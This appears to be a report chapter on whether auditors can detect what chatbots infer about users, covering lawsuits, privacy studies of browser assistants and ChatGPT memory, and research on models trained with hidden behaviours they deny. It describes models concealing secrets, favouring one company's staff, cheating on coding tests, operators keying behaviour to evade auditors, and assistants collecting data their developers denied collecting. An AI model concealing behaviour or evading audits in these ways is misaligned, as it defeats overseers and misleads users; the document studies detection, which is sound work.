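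In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim in Mobley v. Workday to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The plaintiffs did not have to prove at that stage that Workday's software discriminates. In July the judge ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on certain AI features, information that no applicant could have obtained from a rejection email. Mobley can win on age without showing that the software infers it, because the law also covers a practice that disadvantages older people through some other feature, such as graduation year. Even a victory might therefore not establish whether the software infers age, unless discovery reveals which features it uses.

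Two job applicants sued Eightfold AI in California in January 2026. They allege that, without applicants' knowledge, the company collects information about them from outside their applications and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for each person's likelihood of success. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses only what applicants choose to share or its customers provide.

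The applicants argue that the score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on credit files and background checks. If the courts agree, an employer that wanted to reject an applicant because of the report would first have to give them a copy and a chance to dispute it. The United States has no general right of access like the GDPR's, so this would give job applicants there some of what the Austrians got by submitting a form. The plaintiffs would have to show that Eightfold produced such a report and failed to follow the Act's rules, which the company's own records could prove or disprove. They would not have to show that the score is biased or reflects a sensitive trait.

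## Can outsiders tell what a chatbot infers about its user?

A chatbot can draw a conclusion about its user without leaving a record, such as an applicant's score, that a court could order the company to hand over. Suppose a user tells the imagined company's chatbot about being sick every morning, and later in the same conversation asks for a dinner menu. The chatbot leaves out wine, raw fish and soft cheese. For that answer, its model has treated the user as possibly pregnant. The company need not store that conclusion, and only the text of the conversation may remain after it ends.

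Advertising systems are easier to study than chatbots. An ad platform keeps its categories stable because advertisers pay to reach them, but a chatbot has no fixed list of traits. It could infer that a user is estranged from a parent or about to resign, and no auditor can test for every possibility. In an ad experiment, the signal and the response also occur in different places. The AdFisher browsers, for example, visited websites about substance abuse, and the ads appeared on a news site. With a chatbot, the remark that reveals the trait is often part of the request, so the answer may change only because the remark is relevant to it. The user with morning sickness might get a bland menu because bland food suits nausea, whatever the cause.

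Many chatbots now have a memory that carries information from one conversation to the next. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes remembering from inferring. If a user mentions feeling sick in the mornings, a saved note of that repeats what the user said, while a note that the user is pregnant adds a conclusion. Memory lasts long enough for outsiders to examine, so much of the evidence about chatbots concerns what they remember.

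### Why asking the chatbot proves little

The easiest test is to ask the chatbot what it knows about its user. The reply is weak evidence of what the model inferred earlier, because the model composes it when asked, from whatever text it has available. For example, a user might mention morning sickness while asking for a menu. If the chatbot is later asked whether the user is pregnant, it can use that remark to infer the pregnancy for the first time. A yes shows that the model can make the inference on request, but not that it did so when it wrote the menu.

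Asking a chatbot about a trait can even lead it to infer that trait. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) asked five yes-or-no questions of ten AI browser assistants that had no information about the user. Two assistants, Sider and Monica, answered yes when asked whether the user was born in the 1980s and whether the user liked equestrian sports. Both then included a horse-related activity when asked for holiday ideas. The researchers suspected that these assistants had treated the questions as facts about the user.

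Better-worded prompts reduce guessing. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of whether models infer demographic traits from a user's question, includes a prompt that tells the model to look for concrete clues and to answer "Unknown" if it finds none. But the model is still responding to an instruction to look for clues, so the result measures what it can infer when asked.

An investigator who asks a chatbot to describe its user should expect part of the description to be made up. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 language models on similar tasks. Each model was given three facts about an invented person, such as an occupation and a hobby, and then did six tasks, which included choosing a birthday gift and describing the person's apartment. A separate model judged how well the three facts supported each of the resulting 143,616 claims. Depending on the model, 35 to 49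 per cent of the claims rested on a stereotype or on nothing. Some invention was unavoidable, since nobody can describe an apartment from an occupation and a hobby. The rate ranged from 27 per cent for concrete tasks to 59 per cent for imaginative ones.

Each model also reviewed its own claims. Qwen3-8B classed 13 per cent of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 49 per cent that way. Models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to have more of them by the judge's count, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With only 12 models, the confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no such relationship. Each model still did better than chance at picking out its own unsupported claims.

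A chatbot's general statements about itself are no more reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well. When Perplexity's browser assistant told Vekaria and colleagues that it did not build user profiles, it may have been repeating what AI assistants generally say. Developers can also train a model to hide information it has.

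Investigators can largely rule out guessing by planting facts too unusual to guess by luck. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, did this with five chatbots in June and July 2026. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each and worked the details into ordinary conversations without asking the chatbot to remember anything. They then deleted the conversations but kept the chatbot's saved memory. ChatGPT's memory page showed 33 of the 83 details, the question "What do you remember about me?" brought out 26, and separate questions about each detail brought out 59. Across the five chatbots, the specific questions revealed about 20 percentage points more of the details than either the memory page or the general question, so a short memory page is poor evidence that a chatbot has kept little.

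These tests measure retention, because the invented users had stated every fact. They are difficult to adapt to inference, because a planted fact must be impossible to guess, while an inferred trait must be possible to work out from the conversation. If the chatbot can still read the conversation, it may answer correctly by inferring the trait only when asked. Deleting the conversation first would help only if deletion works. In one test, Jarin and colleagues deleted the conversations and saved memories and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still gave the planted detail in about 27 per cent of its answers to specific questions, although some could have been guesses when the detail had few possible values, such as relationship status.

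### Ten browser assistants and an invented millionaire

The assistants in *Big Help or Big Brother?* are extensions for the Chrome browser that answer questions about the page the user has open. Vekaria and colleagues chose ten popular ones and invented a single user, a rich man born in the 1980s who lives in southern California and likes horses. An assistant could learn these five traits (location, age, gender, wealth and interests) in one of three ways:

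- **Searching.** The researchers typed statements about the user into Google, and into the assistant's chat if it did not respond by itself. One statement gave a date of birth, and another mentioned a private jet and a mansion worth 100 million dollars.
- **Browsing.** They visited ten web pages, two for each trait, and scrolled and clicked without using the assistant.
- **Summarising.** They visited the same pages and asked the assistant to summarise each one.

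A control run skipped this stage. The researchers then asked about each trait separately, with questions such as "Am I rich?", before asking all five questions together. Next, they asked for three holiday activities based on what the assistant had learned about the user. They chose horses rather than hiking because an assistant might suggest hiking to anyone. To test whether information carried over to a new context, they repeated the five combined questions and the holiday request in a new tab. They ran each test three times and used the majority result.

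| Assistant | Control | After searching | After searching, in a new tab | After browsing | After summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Monica | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| ChatGPT for Google | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot: AI Assistant | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Merlin | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Harpa | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MaxAI | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wiseone | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
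| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TinaMind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number is how many of the five traits the assistant answered yes to. The numbers come from the separate questions, except in the new tab.

The study's best-known result is that four assistants (the first four in the table) showed profiling on all five traits and also suggested horse-related activities, even in a new tab. But by then the user had more or less stated each trait in the searches. For example, it takes very little inference to place someone who lives in Beverly Hills in southern California. The correct answer was also always yes, so an assistant that tends to agree would have scored well. Testing a second invented user with the opposite traits would have exposed that tendency.

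Browsing is the closer test of undisclosed inference, and it produced little evidence of it. Sider and Monica gave the same answers as in the control run, and only Merlin and MaxAI answered yes about a trait they had not recognised in that run. This may be because, judging by the network traffic, none of the assistants appeared to monitor scrolling, clicks or navigation while the user was not using them.

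A yes in a new tab does not prove that an assistant had stored a profile. Copilot: AI Assistant kept the user's whole chat history in the browser and sent it with every new question, so the model could have drawn the same conclusions again from the earlier statements. ChatGPT for Google sent its questions to the user's own ChatGPT account, which might have kept the earlier ones.

The study's evidence about data collection is stronger. The researchers visited 20 websites, 10 of which required a login, asked each assistant to summarise a page, and recorded the decrypted traffic. Several assistants sent medical records from a university health portal to their own servers and could then answer questions about the patient's history. Merlin also captured what the user typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax authority's refund page, and sent the user's questions to Google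 Analytics. Harpa's developers said in the Chrome store that they did not collect or sell user data, but Harpa collected health records and private messages.

The user had asked for a summary, and an assistant that runs on a server cannot write one without the page. But it can write one without collecting the contents of a form or sending the user's questions to Google Analytics. Perplexity sent only the page's address to its server, which fetched the page itself and so could not read anything behind a login. This limit is better evidence of privacy than Perplexity's own assurance. Wiseone asked for permission on each new site.

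HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, binds health providers, insurers and their contractors. An extension that a patient chooses to install is usually none of these, so Vekaria and colleagues' claim that the collection of medical records clearly violates HIPAA is doubtful.

### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, worked from ChatGPT's records, so they did not have to question the chatbot. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained their data under the GDPR's right of access and donated it. The files recorded each time ChatGPT saved a memory, so the researchers could match the memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories in the data of 65 of the 80 users.

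ChatGPT had saved 96 per cent of the details without an explicit request. The researchers searched the users' messages for terms such as "remember" and "note that", and found 84 requests. The terms they list are English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. OpenAI told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

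The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the memories. It labelled 28 per cent as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7 per cent as containing special-category data, most often about health, although OpenAI had said it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Human annotators agreed with these labels only 74 per cent of the time.

GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52 per cent of the memories, and the annotators agreed with it on this category 93 per cent of the time. Of these memories, 73 per cent recorded a desire, such as wanting to make changes in one's life, and 14 per cent recorded an emotion.

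Dash and colleagues also report that 84 per cent of the memories were directly grounded in what users had written. This matters as much as the 96 per cent figure, because a chatbot can save a memory unprompted and still save only what the user told it.

The 84 per cent figure is less precise than it sounds. It is the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, and a long history contains most common words anyway. The comparison also included memories that ChatGPT had saved earlier, so an inference it repeated would look grounded in what the user had said. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47 per cent.

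A second test measured inference more directly. GPT-4o judged how well each memory followed from the user's history:

| Judgement | Share of memories | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | 1,580 |
| Logically inferred | 14% | 290 |
| Weakly supported | 5% | 100 |
| Unsupported | 4% | 80 |

The inferences in the researchers' examples are small. One user asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that the user wanted to improve their energy by changing their diet. Another asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana, a memory the judge considered weakly supported. Some of the "unsupported" memories may have come from uploaded files that the judge could not see.

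By this measure, at most about a quarter of the memories went beyond what the user had said. If ChatGPT inferred sensitive information as often as other information, about 33 of the 2,050 memories would be sensitive inferences. ChatGPT's memory in this sample consisted mainly of things people had told it, perhaps without expecting it to keep them. This raises more questions about storage and notice than about hidden inference. Outsiders cannot use these records to detect any inferences that ChatGPT made but did not save.

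OpenAI has since changed the system. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many conversations and keeps revising what ChatGPT remembers. The current version began to reach paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026, the date of the announcement Thurrott reproduced. Users can now review a summary of these memories. If the new records don't link each memory to one message, researchers will find it harder to trace its source.

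The new process also allows more inference. In OpenAI's example, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July changes after July to a memory that the user went, though the user might have cancelled the trip.

### Election answers with and without memory

Donated records show what information ChatGPT stored, but not whether that information affected later answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University, tested this just before the US midterm elections. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. Some questions were about where the Senate candidates stood on an issue or whom to vote for, and others were about the administration's record or local campaign events.

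The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge saw the four answers together, in random order, and did not know which had used memory.

The researchers needed two answers with memory and two without because ChatGPT's answers can vary even when the setting stays the same. Suppose the answers with memory score 1 and 1.5, and those without it score 0 and 0.5. Comparing each answer with memory to each answer without it gives gaps of 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which average 1. Two answers with the same setting differ by 0.5, so the effect of memory is the remaining 0.5.

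In the real data, this effect averaged 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05). Both shifts are small. An average of 0.1 points could come from a slight change in almost every answer or from a one-point change in one answer out of ten.

Some individual differences were much larger. When a Democrat in Michigan asked for voting advice, the answer with memory off was rated 0, while the answer with memory on was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found only two such outright recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. According to a passage quoted by Tameez (2026) in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, answers with memory were also 3 per cent shorter and cited government websites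 slightly less often. The Algorithms+Elections Project describes its analysis as preliminary and warns that the numbers may change.

The study compares each person with themselves, which rules out many other explanations. Democrats and Republicans may differ in age, location and how they use ChatGPT, but these don't change between one person's four answers. If a judge favours one party, it should do so equally with memory on and off, so most of that bias cancels out. The memory setting is the planned difference, so memory is the likely cause of any consistent gap.

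The setting, however, turns everything that ChatGPT remembers on or off together. ChatGPT's answers to a Democrat might change because the user once told it their party, or because it inferred their party from their job. It might also give climate policy more space because the user often asks about it, which it could do without inferring anything about their politics. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that even a clearly personalised choice can fit several claims about the user.

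The design also misses any inference that does not depend on memory. With memory off, the model often still has access to the user's full name, general location and usage data. If ChatGPT slanted its answers based on a user's name, the slant would appear in all four answers and cancel out.

### Which claims each study supports

Each of the three studies is strongest on a different one of the five claims in an accusation of undisclosed inference.

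| Claim | Browser assistants | Donated ChatGPT records | Election audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator collected relevant data | Proved by the recorded traffic | Proved by the records | Not tested directly |
| Its system inferred a trait | Weak evidence: the user had stated most traits, and the questions invited guesses | Some evidence: up to a quarter of memories went beyond what users had said | Not proved: stated facts could explain the shift |
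| It stored the result | Proved for some chat histories, but not for conclusions about the user | Proved for the memories, including those it inferred | Shows only that something stored affected the answers |
| It used the result | Some evidence, from holiday suggestions made on request | Not tested | Good evidence for memory as a whole, but not for any particular inference |
| It did not tell people | Some evidence, such as Harpa's denial that it collected data | Some evidence: ChatGPT saved sensitive data despite OpenAI's stated policy | Not tested |

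None of the studies traces an inferred trait from the user's words to a changed answer, but a study combining the last two designs could. Volunteers would obtain the memories ChatGPT had stored about them, and researchers would identify those that went beyond what the volunteer had said. ChatGPT's memory summary lets users dismiss details, so each volunteer could dismiss a randomly chosen half of these inferences and ask the same questions before and after. If answers changed more when volunteers dismissed an inference about their politics than when they dismissed an irrelevant one, that would show that ChatGPT inferred, stored and used the trait. The researchers would first have to check that dismissing a detail removes it, given what Jarin and colleagues found about deletion.

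That study would still miss the inference behind the dinner menu, because the chatbot never saved its conclusion that the user might be pregnant. To detect an unsaved inference, investigators can reuse the earlier experiment, in which either the user or the user's sister has morning sickness, and have every user ask for a menu for themselves alone. A third group, whose morning nausea comes from a new medicine, would help show whether the model is avoiding foods that are unsafe in pregnancy or only foods that might upset the stomach.

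## Do auditors find a hidden inference that was planted for them?

Suppose an investigator runs the morning-sickness experiment on a commercial chatbot and finds no difference between the menus. Either the model never inferred the pregnancy, or it did and the experiment missed it. In a field study, the investigator can't tell which, because nobody outside the company knows the right answer. For the same reason, nobody knows what share of hidden inferences outsiders have missed. Researchers have therefore begun to build models with a known secret and score each auditing method by how often an auditor who doesn't know the secret can use it to find the secret.

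### A model that knows the user's gender and denies it

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted a secret, the user's gender, in Gemma 2 9B, a small, openly available model. They trained it further on 500 questions people might ask about themselves, with answers that suited only one gender. One version learned to tell users they needed 18 milligrams of iron a day, the usual figure for women aged 19 to 50. Another learned to give the figure for men, 8 milligrams. The researchers also trained both versions to reply that they could not determine the user's gender if asked. On 400 two-choice questions whose correct answer depended on gender, the trained models did far better than the original, which scored near chance.

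The auditor was a smaller language model. The researchers told it that the target knew the user's gender, showed it a single exchange and asked it to guess male or female. In the harder test, the user asked a direct question such as "Just between us, what's my gender?", which the target usually refused to answer. The auditor also received one extra piece of evidence.

| Extra evidence | Access needed | Correct guesses |
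|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| A reply to a prompt full of examples in which assistants reveal secrets | Black-box | 56% |
| A reply generated with random noise added to the model's internal numbers | White-box | 57% |
| Words suggested by the internal numbers (logit lens) | White-box | 66% |
| Descriptions of active internal features (sparse autoencoder) | White-box | 87% |
| The model's continuation of a prepared opening to its own reply | Black-box | 95% |
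| The model's continuation of a prepared opening to the user's next message | Black-box | 98% |

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces lists of numbers. The logit lens translates the numbers from a middle layer into the words they correspond to. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the numbers into features, many of which people can describe in words. Both methods revealed some of the secret while the model refused to state it. As a control in a test with ordinary questions, Cywiński and colleagues took the same kind of feature descriptions from the original model instead, and the auditor's score fell to 50 per cent.

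### Why a prepared opening worked best

In a prepared opening, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. A model builds its reply a word or so at a time, each depending on the text so far. A refusal normally begins with the first words, but here the auditor has already written those as the start of a confession, so the most likely next word is the secret. The other successful technique has the model write the user's side of the conversation. The researchers' explanation is that training taught the model to keep the secret when it spoke as the assistant, and this may not carry over when it speaks as the user.

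An opening of this kind also forces a guess from a model that has inferred nothing about the user. The experiment allowed for this by averaging over the versions trained for women and for men, so a model that always answered "female" would have scored 50 per cent. An investigator of a commercial chatbot has no such pair of versions to compare. They could try the same opening on accounts with different histories, but as with any direct question, the chatbot might infer the trait only at that moment.

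Outside auditors may be unable to have a model continue a half-written user message, because chatbot websites ordinarily accept only complete messages from users. Cywiński and colleagues call this technique black-box because it involves only text, but acknowledge that it goes beyond standard access.

The techniques also did badly on another of the team's models, which gave hints about a secret word without saying it. When the auditor asked for the word directly, prepared openings raised the auditor's success rate from about 1 per cent to between 4 and 7 per cent. Training had suppressed the English word, and the rate improved when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

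The gender result resembles the pregnancy example less than it first appears to. The model learned in training that all its users were women, or all men, rather than inferring each user's gender from what that person wrote. The result therefore shows that auditors can extract a fixed belief about users when they already know which trait it concerns.

### Fifty-six models with hidden habits

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) removed that hint in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was inventing citations about AI safety. None of the 14 is a secret inference about a sensitive trait. The closest is giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

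The researchers made four models for each behaviour:

1. They taught the behaviour in one of two ways. Some models trained on 3,000 example conversations that showed it, mixed with as many ordinary ones. Others trained on 40,000 invented documents that described it.
2. They then trained each model not to confess, again in one of two ways. Some models only imitated replies that kept the secret. Others also learned from examples of confessions to avoid.

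The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told that each model had a hidden behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. It questioned the model at length and then submitted ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with only a chat interface. Letting it write prepared openings made no real difference. Success rose to 51.6 per cent when a helper model wrote many varied openings, ran them all and gave the agent the results, and to 53.2 per cent with the same kind of help writing users' messages. The best tool, at 58.0 per cent, had the target continue plain text outside any conversation. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had to write those texts itself, it never used the technique.

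The agent rarely found the target model's favouritism towards Anthropic when it could only chat with the model, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the target had to write the users' messages itself, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor who suspects unequal treatment but does not know which group is affected could try the same approach.

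Success rates differed greatly between training methods. Plain-text continuation succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps because it resembles the text they learned the behaviour from. The hardest models had learned from conversations and were also trained not to confess, using examples of confessions. Average success on them was 22.2 per cent. Nine of the twelve added tools made the agent worse than chat alone, and none improved it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which kind of training best represents future commercial models, so the 58 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often auditors would succeed on one.

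The scoring is also lenient compared with the standard for publicly accusing a company. An agent received full credit even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong, but an investigator who published all ten as allegations would have made nine false ones.

An auditor's failure to find a planted behaviour is weak evidence about the auditor's ability if the model barely shows that behaviour, so the models need to be checked first. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Each had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B, and only seven did. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the intended behaviour more than the untrained model did, but that is a less demanding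 test.

### Does an auditor need to see inside the model?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued for deeper access before these experiments. It distinguishes black-box, grey-box, white-box and "outside-the-box" access. Grey-box access gives auditors some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words. Full white-box access includes the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access gives auditors documents, training data and the company's own test results.

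They argue against relying on black-box tests mainly because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so auditors choose those they expect to matter and miss failures they did not foresee. A company that knows the tests can also train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only the final output cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter added afterwards.

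In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, for example, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) gave language models the profiles of 1,000 loan applicants with the gender left out. They shifted the models' internal numbers in small steps along a steering vector, which is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a concept, here masculine to feminine. They measured how the predicted chance of a bad credit rating changed.

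The black-box comparison stated each applicant's gender and found that Llama 3.1 8B was 0.7 percentage points less likely to give women a bad rating than men. Steering put the gap at 5.1 points. To check whether the larger gap was real, Cyberey and colleagues ran another black-box test that used first names instead of stated genders. With names that belong almost exclusively to one gender, the gap was 4.3 points. The better-designed black-box test therefore found most of the bias, but the researchers ran it because of the steering result.

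Steering also reduces a problem with using names as a proxy for gender. A name conveys more than gender, and adding names changed how much other facts, such as employment history, influenced the ratings. That influence, measured as a share of the variation in the ratings, shifted by up to 0.07 with names but at most 0.01 with steering.

The method was less convincing on a simulated criminal trial, where models decided whether to convict based on a short text by the defendant. For Saul-7B, a legal model, steering towards "black" raised the conviction score by 19.7 points with a vector from one dataset and by 4.6 with a vector from another. Yet describing the defendant in words as black rather than white lowered convictions by 14.7 points, so these results can't all measure the same thing. Although steering shows that a decision depends on a direction inside the model, real defendants or applicants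 may not move the model along that direction.

The three experiments set their auditors different tasks:

| | What the auditor knew | What the auditor had to find | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues | The model knows the user's gender | Which gender | Prepared openings, a black-box technique |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The model has some hidden behaviour | What it is | Plain-text continuation, a black-box technique |
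| Cyberey and colleagues | The trait in question | How much decisions depend on it | Steering, though with no planted answer to score it against |

White-box tools did best where the auditor already had a precise question. In AuditBench, where the agent had to come up with its own questions, it often failed to use internal evidence. For instance, when a sparse autoencoder was applied to a model that cheated on programming tests, it listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles. Steering models towards "honesty" lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the models then admitted to faults they did not have and the agent investigated those faults.

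AuditBench does not refute Casper and colleagues, because an auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box method, including plain-text continuation. The benchmark shows that current tools for reading a model's internals add less than their advocates might have hoped, especially on the hardest models. The best black-box tools also need direct control over the text the model receives, which a journalist typing into a chatbot's website does not have. The chat-only agent, which scored 35.5 per cent, is closer to the journalist's position, but it could also write the hidden instructions that operators normally set. Control of the raw text might therefore help outsiders more than access to the internals.

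*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave automated auditors of coding agents different resources, including a codebase to work from, and reported that the auditors' results can depend on the context they receive.

### How many questions are enough?

Every black-box audit has a limited number of queries, and some hidden behaviour appears only under rare conditions. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out the consequences. Let ε be the chance that one test question meets the hidden condition. The chance that *m* independent questions all miss it is

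(1 − ε)*ᵐ*

If the condition arises in a fraction ε of questions, the auditor needs about 3/ε questions for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit. That is 2,996 questions if the condition arises in one question in a thousand, and about three million if it arises in one in a million. The 127,000 conversations in the study of ChatGPT's first ads would probably have been enough for a condition that arose in one test conversation in 42,000, but not for one much rarer. These figures assume that the auditor recognises the behaviour the first time it appears. The auditor would need more questions if the chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

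Choosing questions cleverly does not always help. Srivastava constructs models whose triggers are scattered as if at random, so every question has the same small chance of hitting one, whatever the auditor has learned. An operator with a secret key could make detection even harder by attaching a code made with the key to every real user's message. The hidden behaviour would then always be on for users and practically never for auditors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible number of queries would reveal it.

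These are worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical models behave this way. The imagined chatbot company's pregnancy score is much easier to detect because signs of pregnancy trigger it, and an investigator who suspects it can put such a sign in every test conversation. The limit matters more for traits nobody has thought to test, and for companies that set out to deceive auditors.

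An auditor with white-box access doesn't have to search for a trigger, but needs a lot of data. Suppose a detector that reads the model's internals is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the hidden condition is present. By Srivastava's formula, about 62,000 real conversations and as many test ones are enough to estimate the resulting harm to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The auditor would have to get the real conversations from the operator, and would need some ground truth to measure the detector's accuracy.

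Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, study how the choice of questions affects what an auditor can detect with a fixed number of them. They assume the auditor already has many models, some with the hidden property and some without. The auditor asks all of them the same questions, converts the answers into numbers and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The auditor then uses the classifier to predict whether a new model has the property.

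Their "discriminative factorization" separates the difference between two models' answers to a question into two factors, how informative the question is and how much the models differ. If ρ is the share of questions that carry no information about the property, then in the simplest case, with enough example models, the chance that *m* randomly chosen questions leave the auditor unable to beat guessing is at most ρ*ᵐ*. With ten questions, this limit is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, if 70 per cent of questions are useless, but about 60 per cent if 95 per cent are useless. Srivastava's rare trigger is the extreme case, where nearly every question is useless. Setting ρ = 1 − ε makes the two formulas the same.

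Helm and colleagues tried this on three auditing tasks. In one, half of 100 chatbots had a single sentence in their hidden instructions directing them to prefer natural, time-tested remedies when giving advice. In another, the auditor had to detect which of 120 systems had access to restricted company documents. The researchers' method picked out useful questions without any information about the questions' topics. On the documents task, the error rate was close to zero with ten of these questions, but above 10 per cent with twenty that the method had rated useless.

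The example models are hard to obtain. Nobody has fifty commercial chatbots known to infer pregnancy and fifty known not to. Researchers could train their own, but the results would apply to a commercial chatbot only if its hidden inference resembled the ones they planted.

### How natural is a planted secret?

Natural inferences may be harder to find than planted ones. Cywiński and colleagues trained in each secret in a single step, and they suggest that secrets which emerge over a long training process may be spread more widely through a model. In an early draft of their study, the gender and secret-word models had trained on little besides their secrets. This biased the models' internal numbers and made white-box tools unrealistically successful on the secret-word model. The team then mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data.

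Other differences may make natural inferences easier to detect than planted ones. Most of the models with planted inferences were trained to deny them, while an ordinary chatbot may have had no training to conceal what it infers about users. Natural inferences also vary between users, so an investigator can compare accounts, which wouldn't help with a model that assumes the same thing about everyone.

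It is also hard to establish what an ordinary model has inferred about a user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls these inferences the "user model" and traced some of the internal components involved. The model read a message about a topic such as lifting heavy weights, then filled in the gender in a Wikipedia-style information box. This shows how the model infers gender when it has to fill in that field, but not whether it does so while planning someone's workout.

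A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, may detect a user's trait only because those numbers preserve the text of the conversation, from which anyone could guess the trait. In a 2024 study, probes trained to recognise users' age, gender, education and social status in conversations with Llama 2 were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the task with a classifier that saw only the text, and it did about as well. For age, for example, both were right 98 per cent of the time, and for gender the text classifier scored 92 per cent and the probes 94. Language models played the users in these conversations, and the cues were in what they wrote.

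*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) tests auditors without planting anything, using Chinese models that give false or misleading answers on censored subjects. Having the model continue text outside the chat format was among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers, and the strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. This is good evidence that AuditBench's best tool does not work only because of how the benchmark's models were made. However, the researchers could score the answers by looking up the censored facts, and there is no comparable record of what a chatbot has concluded about its user.

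## Could these methods oversee advanced AI at scale?

Most of the investigations described so far examined one company, or a few dozen products, for a few weeks. Anyone who wanted to oversee advanced AI with the same methods would have to extend them in five directions:

1. to many more systems
2. to more traits, including some that nobody has yet thought to test
3. to systems that change every few weeks
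4. to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, sometimes over days or weeks
5. to models that companies use internally and never release.

The imagined chatbot company might update its model twice a month, sell an agent that spends a month organising a user's move to another city, and keep a stronger model for its own staff. Investigators would have to repeat the morning-sickness experiment after every update. A single trial with the agent would take a month, and outsiders could not run one on the staff's model.

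| Method | More systems | More traits | Frequent updates | Long-running agents | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Good, if accounts are available | Needs larger samples | Repeatable, if fast enough | Slow: one run is one observation | Only if their decisions reach outsiders |
| Buying ads | Only systems that sell ads | Needs a suitable audience for each trait | Repeatable, at a price | Little use | No |
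| Network traffic | Good: mostly automatic | Shows data, not conclusions | Repeatable | Shows only what passes through the user's device | No |
| Inspecting software | Slow expert work | Good: one model may list many labels | Work partly restarts with each version | Only if the agent runs on the device | No |
| Access requests | Good: a standard form | Good: one request covers every stored label | Shows one moment | Shows stored memories, if the company finds them | Only data about the requester |
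| Discovery and regulators | Poor: often years per case | Good | Good, if old versions survive | Good, if logs survive | Yes |

The methods that are easiest to automate reveal the least about inference. Investigators can record the traffic of dozens of chatbots using much the same procedure, but legal discovery, which reveals far more, can take years for a single company.

The last column has one exception. If a company uses an internal model to sort job applications, investigators can still test the model by sending in matched résumés, as researchers did with employers long before AI. They cannot test a model whose decisions never reach anyone outside the company.

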